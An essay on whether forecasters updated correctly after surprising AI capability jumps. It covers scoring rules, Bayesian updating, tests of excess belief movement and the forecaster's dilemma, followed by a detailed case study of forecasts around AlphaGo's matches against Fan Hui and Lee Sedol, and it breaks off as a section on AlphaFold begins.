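# Did forecasters update correctly after surprising jumps in AI capability?

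## What a correct update looks like and how to test for one

AI forecasting means stating in advance what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Forecasters include AI researchers answering surveys, specialists in fields such as Go or protein chemistry, generalists who compete in forecasting tournaments, traders in prediction markets, and users of websites that pool people's guesses. Since 2016, AI systems have beaten one of the world's best Go players, written fluent prose, predicted the shapes of proteins and solved olympiad mathematics problems, in each case years earlier than most recorded forecasts.

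A surprise here is an outcome to which the recorded forecast gave a low probability. An update is the change a forecaster then makes in response to the evidence. If the change is smaller than the evidence warranted (an under-update), later evidence will tend to push the forecast further in the same direction. If it is larger (an over-update), the forecast will tend to move back. A forecaster can also revise the wrong forecasts through errors in transfer, which is applying a lesson from one field to another. For example, they might apply the lesson of Go to a field where it doesn't hold, or fail to apply it to one where it does.

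Most of what follows is about how to work out how far forecasters should have moved their forecasts after a surprising jump in AI capability. This is much harder than saying in hindsight that they should have seen the jump coming.

### What a recorded forecast is, and how to score it

A usable forecast needs a question with a fixed meaning and rules, written beforehand, for deciding the answer (forecasters call that decision the resolution). The forecast is usually a probability, such as a 12% chance that an AI system will pass some test by the end of next year. On questions of timing, people often give a median date instead, which they think is equally likely to be too early or too late. An interval adds a range, such as 80% confidence that the date falls between 2028 and 2050. A group's median is the middle answer when its members' answers are ranked, and surveys often report the median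 of many people's median dates.

The standard score for probabilities is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*). Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 12%, 70% and 20%, and the first two happen. The squared gaps are 0.774, 0.090 and 0.040, which average 0.301. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Without the first event, which surprised them, their average would be 0.065.

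That doesn't make the 12% a bad forecast. Things with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight, and a forecaster who really believes 12% can do no better than to say so. Saying 12% gives an expected score of 0.106. Shading it up to 30% gives 0.138, and rounding it down to zero gives 0.120. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, uses the term "strictly proper" for scores with this property. (The expected score of an honest forecast *p* is *p* × (1 − *p*), a quantity that comes back below.)

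Other kinds of forecast need other scores. The matching score for a median is the absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast and what happened (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015, *Forecaster's Dilemma*). A forecast that covers a full range of possible dates can be scored by calculating a Brier score for each cutoff, such as "by 2027", "by 2028" and "by 2029", and adding them up. Metaculus, a large public forecasting website, uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the best possible result on a yes/no question is +99.9 and the worst is −897.

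All of these compare a forecast with an outcome rather than directly grading an update, and a question like "when will machines do every job?" may have no outcome to compare with for decades.

### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of an update. Suppose a forecaster is torn between two pictures of AI progress and puts 80% on "slow" and 20% on "fast". Then an AI system does something striking. Under slow progress a result like that had a 5% chance of turning up by now, and under fast progress it had a 40% chance. So before the event the forecaster should have given it

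0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12.

The result was a surprise, with a prior probability of 12%. The fast picture contributed 0.08 of that 0.12, so after the event the probability of "fast" should be 0.08 / 0.12, or 67%.

The forecaster's probability of a second result of the same kind is now 0.33 × 0.05 + 0.67 × 0.40, or 28%. That is more than double the old figure but still well under half. If the second result also arrives, the forecaster will again have put a low probability on something that happened, without having made a mistake. The probability of "fast" then rises to 94%, and the chance of a third result to 38%. Even certainty that progress is fast would raise that chance only to 40%, the rate at which such results occur when progress is fast. People who argue that forecasters can't be learning because surprises keep coming often skip this calculation.

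The 5% and the 40% are judgements, and two careful people can differ about them. Someone who puts the chance of the result under fast progress at 10% instead of 40% should move only from 20% to 33%. The calculation also treats the second result as independent evidence. If the same laboratory got both results with the same method, the second partly repeats the first and should count for less.

### Drift and reversal

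If the striking result had not appeared, the probability of "fast" should have dropped from 20% to about 14%. A 12% chance of going to 67% and an 88% chance of going to 14% average out to 20%, the forecaster's starting probability. For any rational probability on a fixed question, the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the probability one holds now. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be at 30% next year should therefore be at 30% today.

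A forecaster can still predict the direction of an update. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person should be 99% sure that their credence will rise, but it would rise only to 100%, and a 1% chance of it falling to zero balances this. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that a credence has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. So a sceptic who puts some AI milestone at 1%, and suspects that the next impressive system will raise that to 10%, should give that at most a 10% chance of happening. If the sceptic thinks it is more likely than that, their 1% estimate is already too low.

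Steady drift in one direction therefore suggests an under-update, but it doesn't prove one. The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a disaster will happen unless somebody, at some random moment, finds a way to prevent it. Each month without a solution raises the probability of disaster. These rises are small and likely, while the possible fall is large and unlikely, so the expected change is zero. When an event has a deadline, its probability can drift down in the same way. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, the probability that it happens by the end of the year falls from 46% at the start of January to 5% at the start of December, unless the event occurs and the probability jumps to 100%. That decline can look as if the forecaster was too slow to lower the estimate, even though the estimate was correct every month.

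One reply to the post gives a reason why even a suspicious drift may not justify moving further in the same direction. A listener might hear one acquaintance after another announce a new belief in something. Each announcement is some evidence, but they may all rest on the same few facts, and a listener who counts each one separately will drift steadily upward and overshoot. Extrapolating the trend to its end would then make the error worse, and the listener should instead reverse some of the updating.

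Reversals are ambiguous in the same way. A probability that jumps after a surprise and falls back over the following year looks like an over-update, but a good forecaster may also have learned from a quiet year that the surprise was a one-off. A single series of forecasts can seldom show which happened. Evidence of incorrect updating comes from patterns across many questions, either repeated drift in the same direction with too few jumps the other way to balance it, or jumps that reverse on average.

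### Comparing movement with the reduction in uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a statistical test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing the right probability. The test compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time, with the reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty at any moment is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence looks like and however it arrives. Large changes in a forecast can therefore be rational if, on average, uncertainty falls by a matching amount.

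In their example, a forecaster estimates the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The starting probability is 1/4, so the starting uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0, and movement is (1/4)² = 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 1 or 0, and movement is (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, as it should.

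The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *q*). A rational forecaster's *q* equals *p* on average, so the expression averages zero. The average is positive when probabilities tend to fall back towards 50% (too much movement) and negative when they tend to move further away from it (too little). When *p* is exactly 50%, the first factor is zero, so the test can't detect any mistake in the forecaster's next update.

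The test can establish little from a short record. Consider a forecaster who starts an AI question at 20% and goes to 60%, 25%, 55% and 20% before the answer turns out to be no. Movement is 0.535, against a starting uncertainty of 0.16. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a rational forecaster would show that much movement on such a question at most 30% of the time, which is suspicious but not conclusive. A forecaster who climbs from 20% to 100% in steps of ten points has a movement of only 0.08, half the expected amount. Too little movement in a single series can't show that a forecaster was irrational. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election only by getting through the campaign without a gaffe. As weeks pass without one, a rational observer raises the probability of winning in tiny steps, and total movement stays near zero. Their most cautious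 bounds set no lower limit on movement even for twenty separate questions starting at 50%. For two hundred, the limit is about 15, against an expected 50. Their main test pools many small revisions and is much more sensitive, but they advise against using it unless total movement is at least 3.

The test readily detects forecasters whose estimates swing back and forth but often misses those who update too gradually. This matters a great deal for AI, where critics commonly accuse forecasters of updating too little.

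Augenblick and Rabin found excess movement where they had enough data to test for it. They took 593,218 probability estimates by 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and 64% of the volunteers showed an excess. The excess was a stable trait among the more active forecasters, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of a year. Price movement on the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, was within 5% of the rational benchmark. The volunteers were paid for taking part and not for accuracy, which may have made them more careless than people with money at stake. Still, the result counts against the assumption that human forecasters are naturally slow to update.

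### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Part of the explanation may be that the direction of the error depends on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. They varied the mix of suits so that the card ranged from an almost worthless clue to a nearly decisive one. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but people treated very weak clues as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong clues as about two thirds as strong. People switched from overreacting to underreacting at a clue that points to the right deck 64% of the time.

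The same pattern appeared among basketball fans estimating a team's chances during a game, who overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones. Sports betting prices and stock-index options also moved too much far from the end of the event and too little close to it. Augenblick and colleagues argue that people can tell which direction a piece of news should move their estimate but have only a rough sense of how far, so they treat every clue as closer to moderate strength than it is.

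A surprising AI result is, almost by definition, strong evidence. In the worked example, the result was eight times likelier under fast progress than under slow. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card data, people would react as if it were only about 4.6 times likelier, and would raise the probability of fast progress from 20% to 54%, when it should rise to 67%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the curve for cards carries over to AI. On the same curve, people overreact to weak evidence. Ten minor, independent news items, each 1.1 times likelier under fast progress, are together 2.6 times likelier, but people would react as if they were 4.4 times likelier. A forecaster could therefore under-update on the famous result and over-update on the minor news around it, and the total might look about right by luck.

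The effect was weaker in people with more practice at the task, which is some reason to expect less of it from experienced forecasters. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants with the same information underreacted when they had to infer a hidden state of affairs and overreacted when they had to revise a forecast of a future outcome. AI forecasters do both, sometimes in one sitting, when they judge whether AI progress is on a fast path and predict what score the next model will get. The laboratory work gives good grounds to expect errors, but not to predict their direction in a given case.

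### Why median dates behave differently

Much of the AI forecasting record consists of dates, and the rule against predictable drift does not apply to a median date. Suppose an achievement has a constant 6.7% chance of arriving in each year. The median wait is then ten years, so a forecaster asked in 2016 should say 2026. If the year passes without success, the median wait is still ten years, and the right answer in 2017 is 2027. The forecaster is updating correctly by moving the date one year later for each year without success.

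The median date can properly slip faster than that. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a model by Tom Davidson in which each year is one attempt at building human-level AI, with an unknown chance of success. Each failure is then a reason to think the task is harder than it looked. Someone who starts with a chance of 1 in 100 and holds that estimate loosely should be at 1 in 200 after a hundred failures, while someone who holds it firmly should be at about 1 in 110. For the person who holds it loosely, the median date moves two years later for every year that passes without success.

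Surprises move forecasts in the other direction, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the forecaster with 80% on slow progress and 20% on fast gives some larger goal a 2% yearly chance under slow progress and a 15% yearly chance under fast. The median wait is nearly 24 years. After the striking result raises fast to 67%, the median wait is about 7 years, so one event has brought the date forward by almost 17 years. If three years then pass without the goal being reached, fast falls back to 57% and the median lands nearly 12 years after the surprise, about five years later than the forecaster said at the time. Every one of these updates is correct, though a critic would see an overreaction followed by an embarrassed retreat.

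Forecast dates slip in repeated surveys of AI researchers and swing by years on Metaculus, but movement alone doesn't show that the forecasters made a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin's test can't show it either, because the test relies on probabilities having a fixed scale from 0 to 1. They show that for a running estimate of some other quantity, any path could be very likely under some process. Judging a moving date therefore requires knowing what the forecaster thought drives progress. If the forecaster was following a trend line and the year's results fell exactly on it, the date should not have moved, and a slip needs explaining.

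### Three tests

The first test of an update is the accuracy of the next forecast. A surprise is usually followed by similar questions, which later resolve. We can compare three forecasters on the second result in the worked example, where the correct chance was 28%.

| Forecast for the second result | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Average when the true chance is 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
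| 12% (no update) | 0.774 | 0.014 | 0.227 |
| 28% (correct update) | 0.518 | 0.078 | 0.202 |
| 70% (over-update) | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.378 |

The correct update scores best on average, although one of the other two always beats it on any single question. Its average lead over not updating is only 0.025 per question, and it would take roughly 125 independent questions for a gap of that size to reach twice its standard error. Records of AI forecasts are usually much shorter, so this test can expose a gross over-update fairly quickly but can hardly detect a modest under-update.

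The second test is whether forecasts on a fixed question kept moving in the same direction after the first revision or moved back. For probabilities, it can use Augenblick and Rabin's comparison. The test is useful because it can be run before the outcome is known. Its weakness is that forecasters also receive real news in the meantime. If AI progress in fact sped up after the surprise, forecasts should have kept moving, and the continued movement doesn't show that the first revision was too small.

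A test should also check the breadth of the revision, meaning which other forecasts moved and whether those fields went on to develop as the new forecasts implied. In the worked example, if "fast" describes AI as a whole, because the result came from something general such as larger computers or a widely useful method, then the chance of a comparable surprise in every other field should also go from 12% to 28%. If "fast" describes Go alone, because the game has perfect rules and a program can play itself millions of times, the other fields should stay at 12%. Both readings can be reasonable on the day of the result, and only the later record of the other fields can show which was right.

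### The trouble with choosing surprises

In the table's first column of scores, which covers the case where the second result happens, the forecaster who jumped to 70% has by far the best score, even though that forecast was the worst on average. Studying only the occasions when AI did something startling amounts to reading only that column.

Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and demonstrate it with a simulation. One simulated forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance about each outcome and reports it honestly. Another, the "extremist", knows the same things but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the honest forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Among only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the smaller error, 1.16 against 1.35. They note that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, much of the attention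 went to economists who had predicted it, as though that showed superior ability. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect an audit only after a catastrophe have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of one, because nobody checks their forecasts for the years when nothing happened.

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of a hundred separate AI milestones a 12% chance, and about twelve happen. If someone scores only those twelve because they made the news, the forecasters' Brier score is 0.774. Over all hundred it is 0.106, the best achievable when each milestone has a 12% chance. Choosing cases because they were surprising makes forecasters look too cautious even when their forecasts are correct.

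Lerch and colleagues suggest sorting by the forecast and never by the outcome, for example by taking everything that forecasters put near 12% and counting how many of those things happened. Where nobody kept the full list, the next best method is to start from the date of the surprise, leave the surprise itself out of the score, and count every forecast made afterwards, including those on questions where AI then did less than people expected. This still leaves some bias, because a person who chooses in 2026 to study AI rather than a technology that stalled already knows that AI moved fast. Forecasters who changed their forecasts most after each surprise will tend to look wise in such a history, and some of them will be like the extremist in the simulation.

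## Go before and after AlphaGo

Nobody kept a full list of forecasts about computer Go before 2016. The surviving evidence is a show of hands, a trend line and a few remarks to journalists and colleagues. Most accounts of how much AlphaGo surprised the experts rely on one or two of these.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Go programs stayed at amateur level long after that. Go allows far more moves than chess, and nobody could write a good rule for judging who is ahead. Players measure strength in dan, and one amateur dan is worth roughly a one-stone head start. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps.

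### Forecasts before the announcement

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery held a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, to which it expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to come. During one panel the moderator asked Ken Thompson, co-inventor of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, when computers would master Go. Thompson recalled that at a computer chess championship around 1980, everyone else had been far too optimistic about when a computer would beat the human champion. His own forecast had been 2011, which was 14 years too late. The moderator then asked for a show of hands on Go, starting at 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. Several people chose ten years. One person chose less than ten, and the room laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than four years later.

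This episode mainly shows that a room of eminent computer scientists found "under ten years" funny. It is weaker evidence of their forecasts than it sounds. "Ninety years" could have meant "about 90 years from now" or "at some point in the next 90", and people seem to have understood it both ways. Someone who thought ten years was the upper limit might have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten". Many people never raised a hand. The moderator also started with the longest wait, just after a famous speaker had warned against optimism, and both probably pushed the answers later.

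The trend lines did better. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the past progress of Go programs. His trend line reached superhuman play in four years, one year too early, as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage recounts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). Progress on KGS, a popular Go server, then slowed for a while. Brundage thinks anyone who had redrawn the line in early 2015 would probably have pushed the date back. That would have been a reasonable update, but a delay of more than two years would have made the forecast less accurate than the original.

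In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar trend, writing that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. But in June 2012 the program Zen already had an amateur rating of 5 dan on KGS, and the best humans were probably less than five stones stronger than that. At one stone a year, Zen would have caught up around 2017. The rate of improvement was clear to everyone, so the disagreement was about how far the programs still were behind the best humans.

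The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. In 2014 he told *Wired* that a computer win was perhaps ten years away. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage at a conference in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

If Coulom's "ten years" was a median with a constant yearly chance (6.7%, as in the earlier example), the probability of a program beating a top player by March 2016 was roughly 13%. Coulom's own probability may have been quite different, but 13% is a reasonable estimate of how surprised someone who believed "ten years" should have been.

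Brundage argues that the surprise was less general than DeepMind and the press made it sound, because nobody had rigorously asked experts about the future of computer Go. He seems to be right about specialists. The 2012 show of hands had no clear question and no defined sample. The first large survey of AI researchers came later in 2016 and asked about a harder task, winning with no more practice games than a human champion has had. But Brundage's own counterexamples weren't gathered rigorously either. Bowling's answer came in a conversation, and people remember Yamashita's trend line partly because it came close. Some evidence also suggests that the ten-year view was common. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed AlphaGo's first professional match, described the feeling among Go players as "another 10 years or so" in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

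### Fan Hui's defeat

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using about 30 million moves from recorded games. The program then played against itself, which improved this network and produced examples for training a second one to estimate who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead through possible continuations, using the two networks to choose which ones to explore.

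In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, and won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it published a paper in *Nature* and announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March for a prize of $1 million.

The only proper forecast from before the news was made while Fan's loss was still secret. On 22 December 2015, two months after the match, Metaculus users began forecasting the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the crowd's forecast was 30% before the announcement and 90% after it. The remaining 10% reflected disagreement over whether the match was official enough to count.

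If the chance stayed at 30% a year, the median wait would be about two years, so this crowd did not expect to wait a decade. Its question was easier than Coulom's, because a win against any professional counted, and people who join a forecasting site to bet on Go programs may be unusually optimistic about them. Still, the win was only a moderate surprise to the one group that had written down a probability.

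### Why people disagreed about Lee

Fan Hui was a much weaker player than Lee. *Human vs Machine*, a CNRS News article by the researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud, placed Fan between 600th and 700th in the world. But AlphaGo had won every formal game against Fan, so nobody knew how much stronger than him it was, and it had five months to improve before playing Lee.

Go players, like chess players, use Elo ratings, which turn a gap in points into a chance of winning. A player who is 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. In the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016), one amateur noted that a ratings site gave Fan about a 3% chance of winning a single game against Lee. Another pointed out that a player needs about an 87% chance in each game for a 5–0 sweep to be an even bet. Under the Elo formula, a program that beats Fan 87% of the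 time should beat Lee in about 17% of single games and about 4% of five-game matches.

So a forecast of around 5% was about right for the October version of AlphaGo, and the mistake was applying it to the March version. Suppose the program had an 80% chance of winning (an invented figure) if DeepMind's work over the winter had succeeded, and a 4% chance if it hadn't. A forecaster who gave AlphaGo a 65% chance would then have to be about 80% sure that the work had succeeded, while one who gave it 8% would have to think this only about 5% likely.

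Uberdude recalled reports that AlphaGo had been at about amateur 3 dan in February 2015, and estimated that it had reached a European 8 dan or better by October, a gain of five grades in eight months. Uberdude expected diminishing returns and predicted that Lee Sedol would win 5–0 or 4–1.

In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* (2016), the Go programmer Anders Kierulf weighed the possibilities more carefully than most. He was confident that the October program was weaker than Lee, citing its shaky sense of when to take the initiative. He also noted that by March DeepMind could train the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, use more computers, and make the search more efficient. He concluded that AlphaGo would be "a different beast" but that Lee would still win, losing a game or two.

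### How the forecasters reasoned

The largest dated record of forecasts is Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016). The question opened on 2 February, and 571 forecasters made 1,224 forecasts. The crowd began to favour AlphaGo on 9 February. On 8 March, the day before the first game, it gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and its forecast had been fairly stable since early February. A second public forecasting site had AlphaGo at 64%. Good Judgment Open's final crowd forecast was 98%, but this isn't evidence of foresight because the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won at least the first two games.

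Some of the site's most experienced users disagreed strongly with the crowd. One, whom another user addressed as a superforecaster, began at 10% and later dropped to 5%. This forecaster argued from Fan's rank that he would be lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee, yet he had won two informal games against AlphaGo. Chess programs had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, so five months looked far too short to the forecaster. The forecaster also relied on Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional who thought that AlphaGo had typical computer weaknesses and would stop improving if it played mostly against itself.

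The other user asked why DeepMind would schedule the match for March, and put up $1 million, if it expected to lose. DeepMind could have waited until May. The forecaster replied, "I don't want to read too much into the DeepMind team's actions."

That was probably the main mistake. Only DeepMind could play its current program against the October one. Cauwet and Teytaud made the same point just before the match. They noted that the engineers admitted the October version would have lost to Lee but said the new one was much stronger, and that this optimism might prove reliable because only the engineers could test the program. This evidence had limits, since a laboratory might accept poor odds for the publicity and $1 million is not much money to Google, but it should have moved a forecaster well above 5%.

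A second superforecaster gave AlphaGo an 8% chance after 45 to 75 minutes of thought in all. When pressed on whether this was a real belief, the forecaster agreed that betting on Lee at 3:2 would be a "no-brainer" at 8%, but wouldn't place the bet, and added that part of the 8% was "playing the game". Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting their true beliefs, but those who want to finish near the top of a leaderboard have some reason to depart from the crowd's forecast. A few published probabilities are therefore probably bolder than what the forecasters believed.

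| Who | Forecast for the match | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Two public crowds, 8 March | 65% and 64% for AlphaGo | 0.12 and 0.13 |
| Hajin Lee, International Go Federation, January | 50% | 0.25 |
| Two superforecasters, February | 8% and 5% | 0.85 and 0.90 |
| Go players' forum poll, start of game 1 | About one vote in six for AlphaGo | none |
| Lee Sedol, February | 5–0 or 4–1 to Lee | none |

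The forum poll needs correcting because some people evidently voted after they knew the result. The final tally is 80 votes for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call", but after the first game Uberdude counted only 17 votes for AlphaGo. After the match, Uberdude congratulated the 7 people who had picked 4–1, but the final tally has 12 votes for that score.

Professional opinion was even more lopsided. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told GeekWire that most Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance of winning. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the program that solved draughts, told *Nature* he would put his money on the human, though he thought AlphaGo could close the gap "within a year or two". Lee himself expected to win in March but was unsure about a rematch a year later (*Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, 2016).

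Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later cited AlphaGo as a case in which superforecasters had failed, and remembered them giving it about a 20% chance. Critics replied that the crowd had given it 65%. Both figures could be right, because the crowd's forecast combined everyone who took part, and the two superforecasters who explained their reasoning at length gave much lower odds. But two forecasts aren't enough to show what superforecasters as a group believed.

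### How much of the jump was hardware?

Brundage published his analysis on 8 March, a day before the first game. He accepted that AlphaGo was impressive but thought that people had compared unlike things, since earlier Go programs came from one or two people with modest computers and AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20.

He took his numbers from DeepMind's paper, which reported ratings for many versions of AlphaGo that shared a design but ran on different amounts of hardware. The weakest used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), which runs neural networks quickly. It rated around 2200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs and rated well over 3000. This is the difference between a strong amateur and a professional, and DeepMind closed that gap by adding hardware. Crazy Stone used no GPUs. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 used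 up to 64, and had gained two or three dan in a few months with the help of neural networks.

From this Brundage concluded that the gain over earlier programs on equal hardware was real but much smaller than the headline gap. He also concluded that if hardware alone can raise a program from amateur to professional level, the range of human skill is fairly narrow. The same project, he reasoned, might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step if it had started ten or twenty years later, on much faster machines.

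Brundage then used the figures to forecast the match. DeepMind had measured the ratings with two seconds of thinking per move. He extended the relationship between GPUs and rating to the equivalent of about five minutes per move, or 150 times as much computing. This gave a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee's level, before counting any improvement to the program itself. He warned that returns to hardware might shrink at higher levels, but concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning. He gave no probability, so the forecast can't be scored, but he used public data and judged AlphaGo's chances better than most Go players did.

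One weakness in the argument is that Coulom and others were forecasting when a computer would win on any budget, not just a small one. A forecaster who ignored the chance that a rich company would take an interest made a mistake about Go, even if the mistake was about money and staff rather than algorithms. Brundage partly concedes this when he writes that forecasters could always have allowed for a burst of new effort. According to the AI developer Alex Champandard, game AI experts at a gathering a year or so earlier had generally agreed that a concerted push by Google or another company could speed up progress.

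The hardware explanation matters more for deciding which forecasts to revise next. If a new idea caused the jump, forecasters should expect surprises in other fields where the idea applies. If money and hardware caused much of it, they should watch fields where large laboratories are about to spend heavily.

### Which updates were right

AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. One match can't show whether 65% was the correct probability, but the result is strong evidence against 5%. The 5% came from a calculation based on Fan's rating, and the flaw in that calculation was visible before the match.

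Forecasters made most of their correct updates in late January and early February, after the Fan Hui news. Those who had moved to 65% had little left to learn from Lee's defeat. Most Go professionals still expected Lee to win easily, and they seem to have judged AlphaGo by its October games against Fan.

One forum member, CutFirstThinkLater, argued that a close match was unlikely. The top professionals are close in strength because they are all near a human limit, and there was no reason to expect a fast-improving program to stop within that narrow range. He or she gave Lee a slight edge but would have bet on AlphaGo to win 5–0, because most Go players underestimated the chance of that result. CutFirstThinkLater later suspected that many bettors who favoured AlphaGo knew nothing about Go and just trusted Google. If so, the public did better than the specialists partly by luck.

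One Metaculus question offers weak evidence that forecasters may have over-updated during the match. After AlphaGo took a 2–0 lead, 73 people answered *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, and the crowd's forecast was 25%. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that Lee won the fourth game. A simple benchmark uses only the match results and assumes that, before the match, every possible value of Lee's chance of winning each game was equally likely. After two losses, it gives him a 50% chance of winning at least one of the remaining three games. After a third loss, it gives him a 33% chance of winning at least one of the last two. The crowd's forecast was below both figures, although forecasters had other reasons to think AlphaGo was much the stronger player.

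The longer-run forecast was better. In January 2017, Metaculus users began forecasting the question *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), and the crowd forecast settled at 1%. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, lost to AlphaGo 3–0 that year.

### What AlphaGo implied for other abilities

The day after the announcement, AI researchers were already discussing uses beyond Go. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn 2016), Francesca Rossi of IBM said the techniques seemed general enough to apply outside games. Bart Selman thought that combining neural networks with search had "tremendous potential". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was more cautious and spoke mostly about Go. After the first game against Lee, Doina Precup of McGill University said that AlphaGo had learned, whereas Deep Blue had needed much more engineering (McGill University, *Experts*).

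Brundage was less sure about the contrast. AlphaGo used some hand-made features, and its designers included people who knew Go very well. He described it as a general way of building narrow systems, which is not much evidence about systems that are themselves general. He said he would change his mind if a version learned from self-play alone, or if the same networks reached superhuman level in other games. DeepMind later produced both in 2017, with AlphaGo Zero and then AlphaZero, which also mastered chess and shogi. Brundage had also asked whether a highly fluent personal assistant from Google would be a surprise, and found the question "difficult to answer".

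Brundage is also one of the few people from this period who wrote down forecasts with probabilities and then scored them. The Brier score of 0.22 that people quote is for the forecasts he made in January 2017 about that year, and it appears in Brundage (2018), *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. In spring 2016 he had extended the trend in AI scores on several dozen Atari video games, where 100% is the level of a professional games tester. He expected the best median score to reach 190–250% by the end of the year, and he reported that two new DeepMind papers had landed in that range, one near the bottom and one near the top. Those forecasts have no Brier score because he did not attach probabilities to them.

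Brundage's results are close to what good calibration would look like on so few questions. Seven of his eleven forecasts came true, and his average stated confidence was 70%. His published score of 0.22 is only slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%, but his calculation includes a sub-forecast that he had said he would leave out. Without it the score is 0.21. Most of his probabilities were between 60% and 80%, and if they had been exactly right, his expected score would still have been 0.19.

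Comparing types of forecast is more informative. The three forecasts he made by extending Atari trends all came true, with an average score of 0.12. Three others, which relied more on his impression of where the field was heading, all failed, with an average score of 0.40. He gave 70% to an impressive result in transfer learning, which means reusing what a system learned on one task to help with another. He gave 60% to speech recognition being essentially solved, and 60% to a program using deep learning finishing in the top three of an annual competition in the strategy game StarCraft.

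Hardware also complicates this comparison. Ape-X, the system that settled the two forecasts about median Atari scores, used far more computing power than earlier systems. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped Brundage judge the results, thought all three Atari forecasts would have been wrong if computing power had been held equal. Scored that way, the whole set of forecasts comes to 0.30, worse than saying 50% every time. Record scores partly reflect how much laboratories spend, so a trend line through them will keep predicting well only while spending grows.

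Brundage had also given a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so that December. When he judged his StarCraft competition forecast a failure at the end of 2017, the larger milestone was a year away. He blamed himself for the opposite mistake on speech recognition, writing that he had updated too much on one expert's optimism.

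## Protein structure before and after AlphaFold

Unlike computer Go before 2016, protein structure prediction has had a regular test with a fixed score since 1994. After a surprising result in 2018, one specialist, Mohammed AlQuraishi, wrote down his expectations. The next result, two years later, surprised him far more.

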